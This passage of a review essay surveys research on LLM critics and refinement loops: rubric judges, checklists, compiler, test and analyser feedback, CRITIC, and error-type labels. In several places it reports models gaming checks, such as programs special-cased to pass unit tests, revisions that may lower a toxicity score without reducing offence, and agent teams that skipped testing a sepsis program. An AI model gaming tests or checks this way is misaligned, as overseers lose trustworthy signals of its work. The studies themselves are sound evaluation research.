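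With 2026 models, checking for one criterion at a time is about as accurate as checking for all of them at once. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three of the cheaper models from their developers. Each model made about 5,000 judgments on nine sets of material that people had already rated, including chemistry answers, chatbot replies and learners' essays. It did this once with one criterion per request and once with the full list of criteria.

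That gave 27 comparisons. The two methods were equally accurate to within five points in 16 of them, joint checking was clearly better in two, separate checking was clearly better in two, and seven were inconclusive. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the two results favouring joint checking remained significant, though one favouring separate checking also did under an alternative test.

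Both results came from the essays, where the judges did badly either way. Joint checking raised Luna's accuracy from 14% to 20% and Gemini's from 30% to 36%. Both models marked the essays much more harshly than people had, and joint checking made them slightly less harsh. Luna's gain was uneven, since its accuracy on syntax more than doubled while its accuracy on cohesion fell from 45% to 33%. This is weak evidence that a judge finds errors better when it looks for them all together.

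The two methods were equally accurate, but Luna's verdicts differed between them 24% of the time. When Luna repeated the same joint request on a sample of the material, 14% of its verdicts changed. The list therefore affected its verdicts beyond random variation, but the changes were about as likely to make a verdict wrong as right.

### How criteria affect each other

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures this effect directly. If $M(c, R)[r]$ is a judge's verdict on criterion $r$ when it reads conversation $c$ with the list $R$, an ideal judge satisfies

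$M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R')[r]$

for any two lists that contain $r$. The paper tests this by lengthening the list, comparing short lists with longer ones, changing the order, and adding criteria that belong to other conversations.

The judges often failed these tests. On a set of medical conversations, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria whether it judged them jointly or separately, but all its verdicts matched for only 36% of the conversations. Small effects add up over lists of up to ten criteria. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 11% chance of changing, only about 30% of lists would stay unchanged. On science questions scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between the model's joint and separate scores grew from 0.20 with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. When the criteria were reordered, the smaller Qwen3-14B kept all its scores the same for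 only 26% of the science answers.

In one example, Qwen3-14B judged an answer about business ethics that cited no source. It gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it judged them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when it judged them together.

People also let one judgment influence another. One example is the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes as an overall impression influencing how people judge individual qualities. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) found a similar pattern in models, including GPT-4. Their scores for different aspects of a text rose and fell together much more than people's did. The business ethics example doesn't fit this pattern, because the two scores moved apart. The model may have contrasted the criteria with each other.

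A separate call removes the other criteria from the prompt, but the model may still misread the one that remains. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of model judges, cites evidence that these judges often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. A module told to look for redundancy may actually mark down anything unclear.

Interference also says nothing about which verdict is right. The paper on rubric interference compared both kinds of verdict with those of GPT-4.1 on the medical conversations:

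| Judge | Joint verdicts that match separate ones | Separate verdicts that match GPT-4.1 | Joint verdicts that match GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 70% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 73% | 77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% | 83% | 82% |

Separate checking has no general advantage when measured by agreement with GPT-4.1, which can also be wrong. The two smallest models did slightly better with the whole list. The researchers then trained the models to make their joint verdicts match their separate ones. This made Qwen3-8B more consistent, but its separate verdicts were the wrong standard to copy, and its joint verdicts then matched GPT-4.1 only 73% of the time, down from 77%.

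A judge can repeat most of its verdicts even when given a very long list of criteria. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a judge applied around 100 yes-or-no criteria to a financial report in a single prompt, and 91% of the verdicts were the same in all three runs. But repeatable verdicts can still be affected by what else is on the list. The Qwen and Llama models agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when they repeated a task, yet they changed many verdicts when the list changed.

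Joint checking is cheaper, though by less than the number of calls suggests. Let $P$ be the cost of reading the question, the answer and the instructions once, and $V$ the cost of reasoning about one criterion and writing a verdict on it. For $n$ criteria, the costs are roughly:

$\text{joint} = P + nV$

$\text{separate} = nP + nV$

If most of the money goes on reasoning and writing, checking for each kind of error separately costs close to what checking for them all at once does. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, separate checking needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini.

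All these experiments test only the critic's verdicts, but a critic in a refinement loop must also write comments that help the reviser. Joint critics may write less about each problem. After the training that brought Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts closer to its separate ones, its joint reports on the medical conversations grew from 405 to 611 tokens because it analysed each criterion in more detail. It is unknown whether the shorter reports would have led to worse revisions.

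### What a checklist adds

Having a list seems to matter much more than how many calls the critic makes. The clearest evidence comes from *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no items, ten on average, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it satisfies every item. The models wrote a first answer without seeing the checklist and then had up to four chances to revise it.

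The table gives the percentage of answers that passed, for the two models that Lee and colleagues tested with every kind of help.

| Help with revision | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, before revision | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| No feedback | 31.3 | 4.6 |
| The full checklist | 75.8 | 48.2 |
| The items that the previous answer failed | 94.7 | 69.7 |

Without feedback, hardly any model improved much. GPT-5 went from 27.5 to 29.1, and many models got slightly worse. Law was a partial exception, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini. With the full checklist, Gemini reached 70.7 after a single revision. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can revise to some extent but struggle to identify what needs revising.

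The last two rows separate the effect of knowing the criteria from the effect of judging an answer against them. Giving Gemini the checklist raised its score by 44.5 points over no feedback, and telling it which items it had failed added another 18.9. With that information, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7 to 98.4. Small models benefited less, and Llama-3.1-8B reached only 30.1.

However, the same checklist supplies the feedback and grades the result, so a model that follows it will score better even if its answer is no better in any other respect. In the last row, the evaluator's mistakes also affect both the feedback and the score, because GPT-4.1 identifies what the model should fix and checks whether it has fixed it.

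Some checklist items may also give away the answer. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) distinguishes general items, such as whether a response is correct, from items about its content, such as whether it gives the height of Mount Everest as 8,849 metres. A reviser that sees the Everest item can copy the number. Most of the original problems in RefineBench came with a reference answer but no checklist, so language models with access to the reference answer wrote one, and Lee and colleagues then reviewed and edited it. They describe the checklist as showing what to revise but not how, though an item like the Everest one would show both.

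Work on exam grading suggests this kind of information matters a lot. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that judges without a rubric gave inflated scores and disagreed more with each other. Nearly all the rubric's value came from the official answer in it.

The timing of the checklist may also exaggerate the value of feedback. Part of Gemini's 44.5 points may come from learning the question's requirements late, as in the required-concepts task that Huang and colleagues reran.

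One RefineBench experiment partly avoids these problems. Lee and colleagues gave models feedback on only half of the checklist items but graded them on every item. The models fixed most of the errors the feedback covered and mostly missed the rest. Feedback apparently did not make the models more careful in general, and the hidden items are a fairer test of this because they were not used in the revision. A critic with a fixed list can therefore be very effective on the errors it covers and have little effect on others.

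Outside a benchmark, there is usually no reference answer to build a checklist from, so a model has to write the checklist from the question alone. This can make judgments less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which GPT-4o correctly picked the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with a rubric that a model had written without special care. In a separate set of 1,147 hard comparisons, replacing models' rubrics with human ones improved the accuracy of leading models by an average of 27%. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* tries one possible remedy, in which the model criticises and rewrites its checklist before using it.

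### The case for a general critic

A general critic can detect an error that nobody thought to list. For example, a critic checking only whether the pens answer makes sense might catch the subtraction of the brother's age. A general critic also needs only one call and no preparation.

A critic that considers the whole answer can also weigh one quality against another, such as the conciseness of a summary against its completeness. But the reviser can do some of this weighing if it receives all the comments in one prompt, as it does in the most successful method Yun and colleagues tested.

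*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison, by Anthropic, of broad and narrow instructions. In the training method it used, one model picks the better of two answers according to a written principle, and a second model, the preference model, learns from these choices to score answers. The specific principles covered five traits, including a stated desire for power and a stated desire for self-preservation. Under the general principles, the model had to pick the answer that was better for humanity, an instruction given in various wordings. One pair of preference models learned from the same questions and candidate answers, so only the principles differed.

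On nine tests of the five traits and close relatives, the specific principles did slightly better than the general ones. The general principles came close on some traits but were weak on whether an AI insists on its own identity, where the preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. On wider tests of harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness, the general principles did better. These results roughly fit the idea that a list helps with the errors on it and a broad instruction helps with the others.

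On the nine trait tests, the general principles worked only with the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters. The next largest, with 52 billion, did much worse. The specific principles also needed a large model for most traits, but with them the smaller model could detect some of the simpler traits, such as a desire for power.

The experiment favored the specific principles by matching them to the questions. Questions about power, for example, came with principles about power, so the judging model always had a relevant instruction. A critic in a refinement loop seldom does, because nobody knows in advance which error the answer contains. The results are also only indirect evidence about feedback, because the models chose between two answers and did not write comments for a reviser.

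A general instruction also leaves more to the model's judgment. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), discussing the same experiment, points out that a model will fill in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data. The result may favour some perspectives over others in ways that are hard to detect beforehand. An instruction to find anything wrong with an answer has a milder form of this problem. If the critic reports nothing, the user can't tell which errors it considered, which a checklist would at least show.

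*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) shows how a team of AI agents can miss a problem when each agent has a narrow job. The researchers had Claude models write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs low, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders, who each wrote one part.

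With Claude Mythos Preview, programs written by teams of agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem if they did notice. Neither reviewing each other's work nor safety reviews by a reviewer told to consider the whole system reliably helped, so asking a critic to look at everything does not guarantee that it will find a system-wide problem.

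The comparison with refinement loops is loose, because these agents were balancing two incompatible goals and had no definite error to correct. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were mostly smaller and narrow responsibilities explained less of them. But MAF divides the work similarly, and none of its modules is responsible for deciding whether the whole answer is right.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tried a written safety specification, the closest thing in their study to a checklist. With it, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by an estimated 15 percentage points across the models, compared with the ordinary team. Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, raised the share by 26 points, and combining this with the specification raised it by 32. Agents given only the specification did not test the program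 more or find more of its failures. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious in the parts they were already writing.

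## Which tools can find which errors?

A checklist gives a critic errors to look for, but the critic still has to recognise them in the answer. Language models often miss errors in their own work, so many refinement loops get feedback from an outside tool, such as a compiler, a set of tests or a search engine.

### Can models manage without tools?

In experiments by Huang and colleagues (2023), models became less accurate when they reviewed their own reasoning without outside information. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the research on self-correction and concluded that it "works well in tasks that can use reliable external feedback", as Kadam notes in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

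Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, revise their answers without tools. One task was SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check clause by clause. Haiku's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and none of its correct answers became wrong. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, Haiku went from wrong to right on 12.75% of questions and from right to wrong on 13.25%, so its accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points.

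Gains were larger on BBEH subtasks whose answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh attempt at the same question, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

Finding an error seems to be harder for models than fixing it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites research in which models could fix an error when they knew where it was but could not find it themselves. It also cites Tsui (2025), who found that the prompt "Wait" led models to make corrections they otherwise didn't make. Some failures to self-correct may therefore reflect habits from training more than a lack of ability.

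### What each tool reports

| Tool | What its message contains | Errors it finds | Errors it misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or interpreter | Kind of error and line | Bad syntax, wrong types, crashes | Programs that run but do the wrong thing | A library missing from the test machine |
| Unit tests | Failing input, expected and actual output | Wrong behaviour on tested inputs | Behaviour that no test covers | A test that expects the wrong result |
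| Static analyser | Line, rule, class of weakness | Known risky patterns | Most flaws in logic and permissions | A pattern that the task requires |
| Calculator or algebra system | The right value, or whether two expressions are equal | Slips in calculation | A correct calculation that answers the wrong question | A step that relies on an unstated assumption |
| Search engine | Short passages from web pages | False or outdated facts | Facts that are hard to find online | An old or irrelevant page |
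| Proof checker | The failed step and what is left to prove | Invalid or missing steps | A formal statement that doesn't match the question | A correct argument with too little detail |
| Constraint checker | The rules that the answer breaks | Broken rules | Rules that nobody entered | A preference entered as a strict rule |

A compiler checks a program before it runs, and an interpreter runs it and reports where it fails. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) separates coarse compiler feedback, which shows only whether the program compiled, from detailed feedback, which gives the reason and location of each error. *PROBE* (2026) reports that mistakes such as missing imports are often easy to fix once the model has the error message, but that run-time failures are much harder to diagnose. Feedback raised the average pass rate in its tests by about five percentage points.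 In *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026), giving models the compiler errors added three to four points for most of the small models tested.

Stronger models make fewer such mistakes but still make them in Rust, a language with strict compile-time checks. *Generative Compilation* (2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks in Rust projects. Running the checks while the model was writing led to fewer compiler errors and more correct programs than running them after it had finished.

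Compilers can also produce vague messages, especially when they explain why they couldn't make code faster. In *AI Coding Agents Need Better Compiler Remarks*, Deo, Campanoni and McMichen (2026) found that precise remarks multiplied AI agents' success rate by 3.3. Ambiguous remarks did harm by leading agents to change what the program did.

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Test reports vary a lot in detail. The online judge in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), an automatic marker for programming problems, returns a single line such as "Wrong Answer at testcase 1 (Score: 0/100)" and doesn't show the input. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a chip-design system that records every signal at each clock tick and gives the model the part of the recording around the first failure.

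Tests miss errors that nobody thought to test for, and a model can fit its program to the tests without solving the task. In the radio-astronomy experiments, Llama and Gemma models improved considerably more on the unit tests used for feedback than on a wider set of cases. Some of their programs seemed to contain special solutions for particular tests.

A static analyser searches a program's text for known patterns without running it. Its alerts are specific, giving a line, a rule and usually a class of weakness, but they can be wrong or incomplete. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, found that the analysers Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs on one benchmark.

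*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human judgments of 1,080 pieces of AI-written code. Semgrep's reports were right 65% of the time and CodeQL's 61%. Humans judged 61% of the code to be secure, so a tool that labelled all the code secure would have been right as often as CodeQL.

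A calculator finds arithmetic errors but not a calculation that shouldn't be there, such as the one with the brother's age in the pens problem. An algebra system can also check whether two expressions are equal, but it may reject a valid step if it hasn't been given an assumption the step depends on. For example, it won't normally accept √(x²) = x, because the equation fails for negative numbers, even though the step is valid if x is a length.

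Proof checkers such as Lean verify that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. They need far more detail than a human reader, so they reject correct arguments that skip steps. An accepted proof shows very reliably that the formal statement is true, but not that it matches the original problem. If someone mistranslates the pens problem as 36 − 7 − 9 = 20, Lean will still accept a proof of that equation.

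A constraint checker compares an answer with a list of explicit rules. For the formula (A or B) and (not A or C), it would report that setting A to true and C to false breaks the second clause. Plan validators work in a similar way, checking whether a sequence of actions is possible and reaches its goal. In a school timetable, a constraint checker can find two classes in one room at the same time, but it can't find a class scheduled on a teacher's day off unless someone has entered that day off.

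A search engine only retrieves passages, so to find an error in an answer, a model has to write the query, decide whether the passage is relevant and compare it with the answer. The model can make a mistake at each step.

### CRITIC, with and without its tools

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, built a refinement loop in which a model uses tools to check its own answers. For factual questions it works like this:

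1. The model answers the question, reasoning step by step.
2. The prompt asks "What's the problem with the above answer?" and includes worked examples. Following them, the model checks whether the answer is plausible (a name, if the question asks for a name) and then whether it is true.
3. The model writes a search query. A program runs it on Google and adds up to 400 characters from the top page to the prompt. The model can use the tool up to seven times.
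4. The model compares this evidence with its answer and writes a critique.
5. The model writes a new answer in the light of the critique. The loop allows three rounds of correction and stops early if the answer stays the same for two in a row.

In one example, the model was asked who runs the fire service in Hertfordshire, England, and named Darryl Keen. Its searches showed that Keen had retired in July 2021 and that Alex Woodman had taken over in September, so it revised its answer. The benchmark marked the revision wrong because its own answer was out of date.

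Another example shows the opposite problem. The question was which screenwriter of the film *Evolution* also co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The model changed its answer from David Diamond to David Weissman, which matched the benchmark's answer. But according to the passages the search returned, the two men co-wrote both films, so the first answer was also right.

For mathematics, the model writes a Python program, and the feedback is the interpreter's error messages and the program's result. To make text less offensive, CRITIC uses Perspective API, a free tool from Google that scores text for qualities such as insult and profanity. The model then receives a message like "The text has 39% toxicity of insult".

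Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without the tools. In the factual tasks, they kept the prompts the same and the model wrote its own evidence in place of search results. These are the results for ChatGPT:

| Task | Before revision | With tool | Without tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (facts) | 64.3 | 74.9 | 67.3 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 79.2 | 81.7 | 79.9 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 42.8 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
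| GSM8K (math) | 72.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| SVAMP (math) | 82.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| TabMWP (math) | 75.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Toxic text (lower is better) | 19.2 | 4.0 | 22.3 |

The factual scores measure overlap with the reference answer, and the mathematics scores are percentages of correct answers. The last row gives the estimated chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic.

Search raised the average factual score by 7.7 points, compared with 2.3 points when the model wrote its own evidence. The interpreter added much less for ChatGPT, which gained 5.7 points on GSM8K with it and 4.5 without it. The interpreter helped the older text-davinci-003 more, turning a 1.8-point loss on the same benchmark into a 2.1-point gain.

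Gou and colleagues' analysis of GSM8K errors suggests why the interpreter added so little. Of 363 incorrect initial programs, only 21 had syntax errors or crashed. Another 61 gave an unreasonable result, such as a negative number of objects, and CRITIC corrected 57% of these. The other 281 ran normally but gave a believable wrong answer, usually because the model had misread the question or left out a condition. CRITIC corrected 27% of those. It also made 41 correct programs wrong.

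The fall in toxicity is harder to interpret because Perspective API both supplied the feedback and measured the result. The model may have learned to lower the API's toxicity score without making the text less offensive to people.

On HotpotQA, Gou and colleagues sorted a sample of wrong answers by hand. Invented or misread facts made up 36% of the errors before CRITIC revised the answers and 7% afterwards. Almost half of the answers marked wrong after revision reflected faults in the benchmark, whose own answers were ambiguous, wrong or outdated. Another 10% had been right before CRITIC changed them.

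### Comparing feedback for code repair

Code is useful for testing feedback because researchers can give a model different messages about the same faulty program and run the revised code. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten rounds to solve each of 1,140 Python problems. Besides compiler messages and test results, some models received comments written by GPT-4o, which played either a novice or an expert. The novice mostly restated those messages and results in words, while the expert could see a correct solution.

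The table gives the percentage of problems solved within the ten rounds. The feedback included compiler messages in every row except the first.

| Feedback | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen1.5-32B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 46.0 | 45.4 | 32.0 | 21.8 |
| Compiler messages only | 46.0 | 45.4 | 32.0 | 21.8 |
| Some tests | 60.3 | 56.2 | 41.1 | 22.9 |
| All tests | 70.5 | 64.8 | 45.3 | 23.0 |
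| All tests, novice comments | 72.5 | 70.8 | 54.3 | 30.5 |
| Expert comments | 89.7 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 61.7 |
| All tests, expert comments | 92.5 | 91.8 | 57.1 | 55.2 |

Compiler messages made no difference because the programs had almost no compilation errors. All of CodeLlama-7B's first programs compiled, for example. Test results helped the stronger models a lot, but CodeLlama-7B hardly benefited until someone put the results into words. Adding test results to expert comments made Qwen1.5-32B and CodeLlama-7B perform worse, perhaps because weaker models struggle with longer and more complex feedback.

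Because the expert had the solution, the expert rows show what a model can do with very good advice, rather than what a model critic can usually provide. Han and colleagues checked that the expert's comments did not leak the code, but a comment can convey the method without quoting the code. As in the oracle setting, feedback can also raise the score merely by keeping the model trying.

In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five models one chance to repair each of 572 faulty Python programs. One of the feedback options was a verdict with no further detail.

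| Feedback | Programs repaired (average of five models) |
|---|---|
| Tests, analyser, verdict and expert comments together | 63.6% |
| Comments from a model that could see the solution | 62.9% |
| Test results | 57.9% |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% |
| Messages from pylint, a static analyser | 49.2% |
| Comments from a model that could not see the solution | 48.8% |

Dai and colleagues call the pylint messages "compiler feedback", but pylint also reports style problems. In one case, a program failed because it passed too many arguments to a function. The model fixed this error when it was given the test report, which included the error. When it was given pylint's messages, which reported unused arguments instead, it tidied up those arguments and left the error in place.

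Comparing the two kinds of written comment suggests that accuracy matters more than detail. Both were specific, but comments written without access to the solution led to fewer repairs than telling the model only that its code was wrong. Test results had an advantage because the tests that produced the feedback also decided whether the repair had worked.

*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and again found test results most useful. This ranking did not hold in a small extension to Java. On 50 programs with logical errors, GPT-4o-mini repaired 86% with a bare verdict and 82% with test results. On another 50 that did not compile, it repaired 94% with the compiler's message and 92% with the verdict. Neither difference was statistically significant.

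The Java tests may have been less useful because their reports often showed little more than that a test had failed. The bugs may also have been too easy. GPT-4o-mini had written them itself and could usually find them without help.

Lunghi and colleagues also tested a static analyser with newer models, running it after each line that the model wrote. When the analyser raised an alert, their program deleted the code from that line onward and added the alert to the prompt. On tasks chosen to trigger alerts, this raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Self-Refine reached 63.5% without an analyser. The main advantage of using the analyser was that the model produced less than a tenth as much text as with Self-Refine.

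An analyser can also make a program look safer than it is. In these tests, its feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but independent security checks showed a significant improvement in only two. Kadam found something similar for general code quality when comparing a loop that used an analyser with writing several programs and selecting the best, with the same number of model calls. The loop did better only on the analyser's own count of problems, and a model judge rated its code lower for every model tested.

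### Using several tools together

A short program shows why the order of checks matters. The function below should add up what a customer has spent.

```
def order_total(db, name)
    query = f"SELECT price, qty FROM orders WHERE customer = '{name}'"
    total = 0
    for price, qty in db.execute(query):
        total += price
    return total
```

Its only test uses a database with one order, for three items at €5 each, and expects a total of 15.

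In the first round, the interpreter reports that line 1 lacks a colon. This error hides the others, because the test cannot run and an analyser that has to parse the program finds nothing. A loop that treats an empty report as a pass would count the program as secure. In one of the methods they tested, Lunghi and colleagues had to guard against this by discarding any revision that the analyser couldn't parse.

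After the reviser adds the colon, the test returns 5 instead of 15, because the loop ignores the quantity. The analyser now flags the query as a possible SQL injection, in which a user's input runs as part of a database command. Someone who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name would get the total for every customer. The two errors are on different lines and their fixes don't conflict, so the reviser can make both fixes at once. It should multiply `price` by `qty`, put a question mark in the query where the name was, and pass the name to the database separately.

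The fix can easily introduce a new error. If the reviser leaves the old quotation marks around the question mark, the database treats the mark as ordinary text and rejects the extra value. The analyser would no longer flag anything, so only running the test again would reveal the problem. Lalonde and colleagues also saw repairs of logical errors that stopped Java programs from compiling. They suggest checking the program with the compiler again after test feedback.

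Rerunning every check still isn't enough if the tests are weak. The reviser could remove the security alert by deleting the condition on the customer's name. The function would then add up everyone's orders but pass the test, because the test database contains only one customer's orders.

Some feedback loops make a program much worse. *AgentModernize* (2026) used AI agents to rewrite old business software and tested whether the new version followed the same rules. Feedback from a validator raised the score from 0 to 53.3% in one scenario, where the first version had only a local error. In another, the corrections caused a series of new errors and the score fell from 75.8% to 12.1%. On average, the agents did about as well without the feedback. The paper recommends going back to the best version so far instead of always keeping the latest.

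A tool's advice can also conflict with the task. One benchmark in the study by Lunghi and colleagues requires web applications to accept connections from outside the machine they run on, and Semgrep flags the setting that allows this. The prompt told the models to put the task first, but in 79 of 83 cases they removed the setting, which made the application unreachable. Every attack on an unreachable application fails, so a security test alone would have counted this as an improvement. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that contradict the task before the model receives them.

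More feedback in one message is not always better. In FeedbackEval, Dai and colleagues found that combining all feedback sources worked best overall, but on bugs from real software projects, models repaired 56.4% of programs with the combination and 58.4% with expert comments alone. They suggest that important information may get lost in a long message.

### Errors without a reliable tool

For some errors, a tool has nothing to compare the answer with. Suppose the order function should leave out cancelled orders, but neither the request nor the tests mention them. A program that includes them would still pass every check in the example. So would one that shows a customer's spending to someone with no right to see it. Lunghi and colleagues list missing permission checks and flaws in business logic among the errors that pattern-based analysers cannot detect.

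Misreading the question causes a similar problem, because the model may write a program or formal proof that is correct for the wrong task. Search can't help with a fact that is missing from the pages it returns. In the CRITIC experiments, one question was how many track and field titles Americans won at the 1904 Olympics. The first search led to a page about the Games, but the extract didn't include the number.

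Whether an explanation is clear or a summary leaves out something important depends partly on the reader. Automatic scores for such qualities usually come from another model, which can make the same mistakes as the writer. FeedbackEval shows the risk of relying on a model's comments in these cases. When the model wrote its comments without seeing the solution, they helped less than simply saying that the program was wrong, and that verdict was reliable only because the researchers already knew that every program was wrong.

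## Does naming the type of error help a model correct it?

Tools and critics usually report the type of error along with other information, such as a line number or the correct value. A few studies isolate the effect of naming the type by giving a model only a label, such as "calculation error".

### A large average gain

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, built EIC-Math, a collection of 1,800 faulty solutions. They started from correct solutions to problems from GSM8K and from MathQA, a harder dataset. GPT-4 then changed one step in each solution to introduce one error of a chosen type, and later steps carried the wrong value forward. Human evaluators checked 180 of the solutions and found that 92.5% met the specification.

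There are nine types, with 200 solutions each, and they partly overlap with the ROSCOE list:

- a wrong calculation, count or unit conversion
- a wrong operator (adding instead of dividing) or a wrong formula (perimeter instead of area)
- a wrong number taken from the question or from an earlier step
- an invented fact
- a missing step

Each model read a question and a solution, judged whether the solution was correct and, if not, wrote a corrected one. In one version of the prompt, Li and colleagues also named and defined the type of error. They defined a calculation error, for example, as one where the numbers and operators are right and only the result is wrong. They ran both versions with and without two worked examples. These are the percentages of GSM8K solutions that five of the models corrected:

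| Model | No type | Type | No type, with examples | Type, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.1 | 92.2 | 88.3 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4 | 85.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 93.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.6 | 47.7 | 16.9 | 59.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.7 | 84.4 | 24.8 | 28.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 6.7 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 5.0 |

Li and colleagues report that naming the error type improved average correction accuracy by 47.9%. This is a relative gain, and it seems to rest on an uneven comparison. The averages for six models on both datasets give 47.9% only if one compares prompts that name the type but include no examples with prompts that include examples but don't name the type. The examples lowered the scores of several models, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit of naming the type. The gain is 42% when neither prompt includes examples and 32% when both do.

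The gains behind this average were also uneven across models. Without examples, Gemini Pro accounted for about three-quarters of the total improvement, and leaving it out reduces the gain from 42% to 10%. With examples, Gemini Pro hardly benefited, and GPT-3.5 accounted for two-thirds of the improvement.

### Noticing an error or correcting it

The detailed results for MathQA suggest that Gemini Pro's jump from 11.7% to 84.4% has an explanation other than the label making it much better at correcting errors. They include the share of solutions that each model judged to be wrong and the share that it corrected. Dividing the second by the first gives the model's success rate on the errors it noticed. The arrows show the change when the prompt named the error type, without worked examples.

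| Model | Judged wrong | Corrected, of those judged wrong | Corrected, of all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% → 96% | 88% → 89% | 83% → 85% |
| GLM-4 | 92% → 95% | 76% → 73% | 69% → 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38% → 85% | 72% → 48% | 27% → 40% |
| Gemini Pro | 11% → 92% | 76% → 74% | 8% → 68% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 79% → 79% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 4% |

Naming the type of error cut the share of faulty solutions that Gemini Pro accepted as correct from 89% to 8%, but the model was no better at correcting the errors it detected. GPT-3.5 detected more than twice as many errors when given the type but corrected a smaller share of them, perhaps because the additional ones were harder. GPT-4 and GLM-4 already detected most errors without this information and gained little from it. LLaMA-2-7B also detected most errors without it, but could correct hardly any in either case.

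Telling a model the type of error in a solution also tells it that the solution is wrong. Li and colleagues did not test a prompt that gave only the second piece of information, so their experiment cannot show how much of the gain depended on naming the type. Such a prompt might have helped Gemini Pro just as much.

Every solution in the test was faulty, so it also could not show whether the label makes models reject correct solutions. A separate test, in which half the solutions were correct, showed that telling models to expect errors can make their judgment worse. Li and colleagues told the models that the work came from a student who was very poor at mathematics. On GSM8K, this lowered GPT-3.5's score for distinguishing correct and faulty solutions from 0.76 to 0.54, and GPT-4's from 0.88 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1.

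The label may still have given the models useful information about calculation errors, which were the hardest type overall for them to identify and correct. On MathQA, GLM-4 corrected 48% of these errors without the label and 64% with it, while GPT-4's rate rose from 71% to 77%. A model told that the error is in a calculation can redo the arithmetic. But with the label, GLM-4 corrected fewer of the solutions that misquoted an earlier step, 62% compared with 71%. Each percentage is based on only 100 solutions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

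### What the label adds to a verdict

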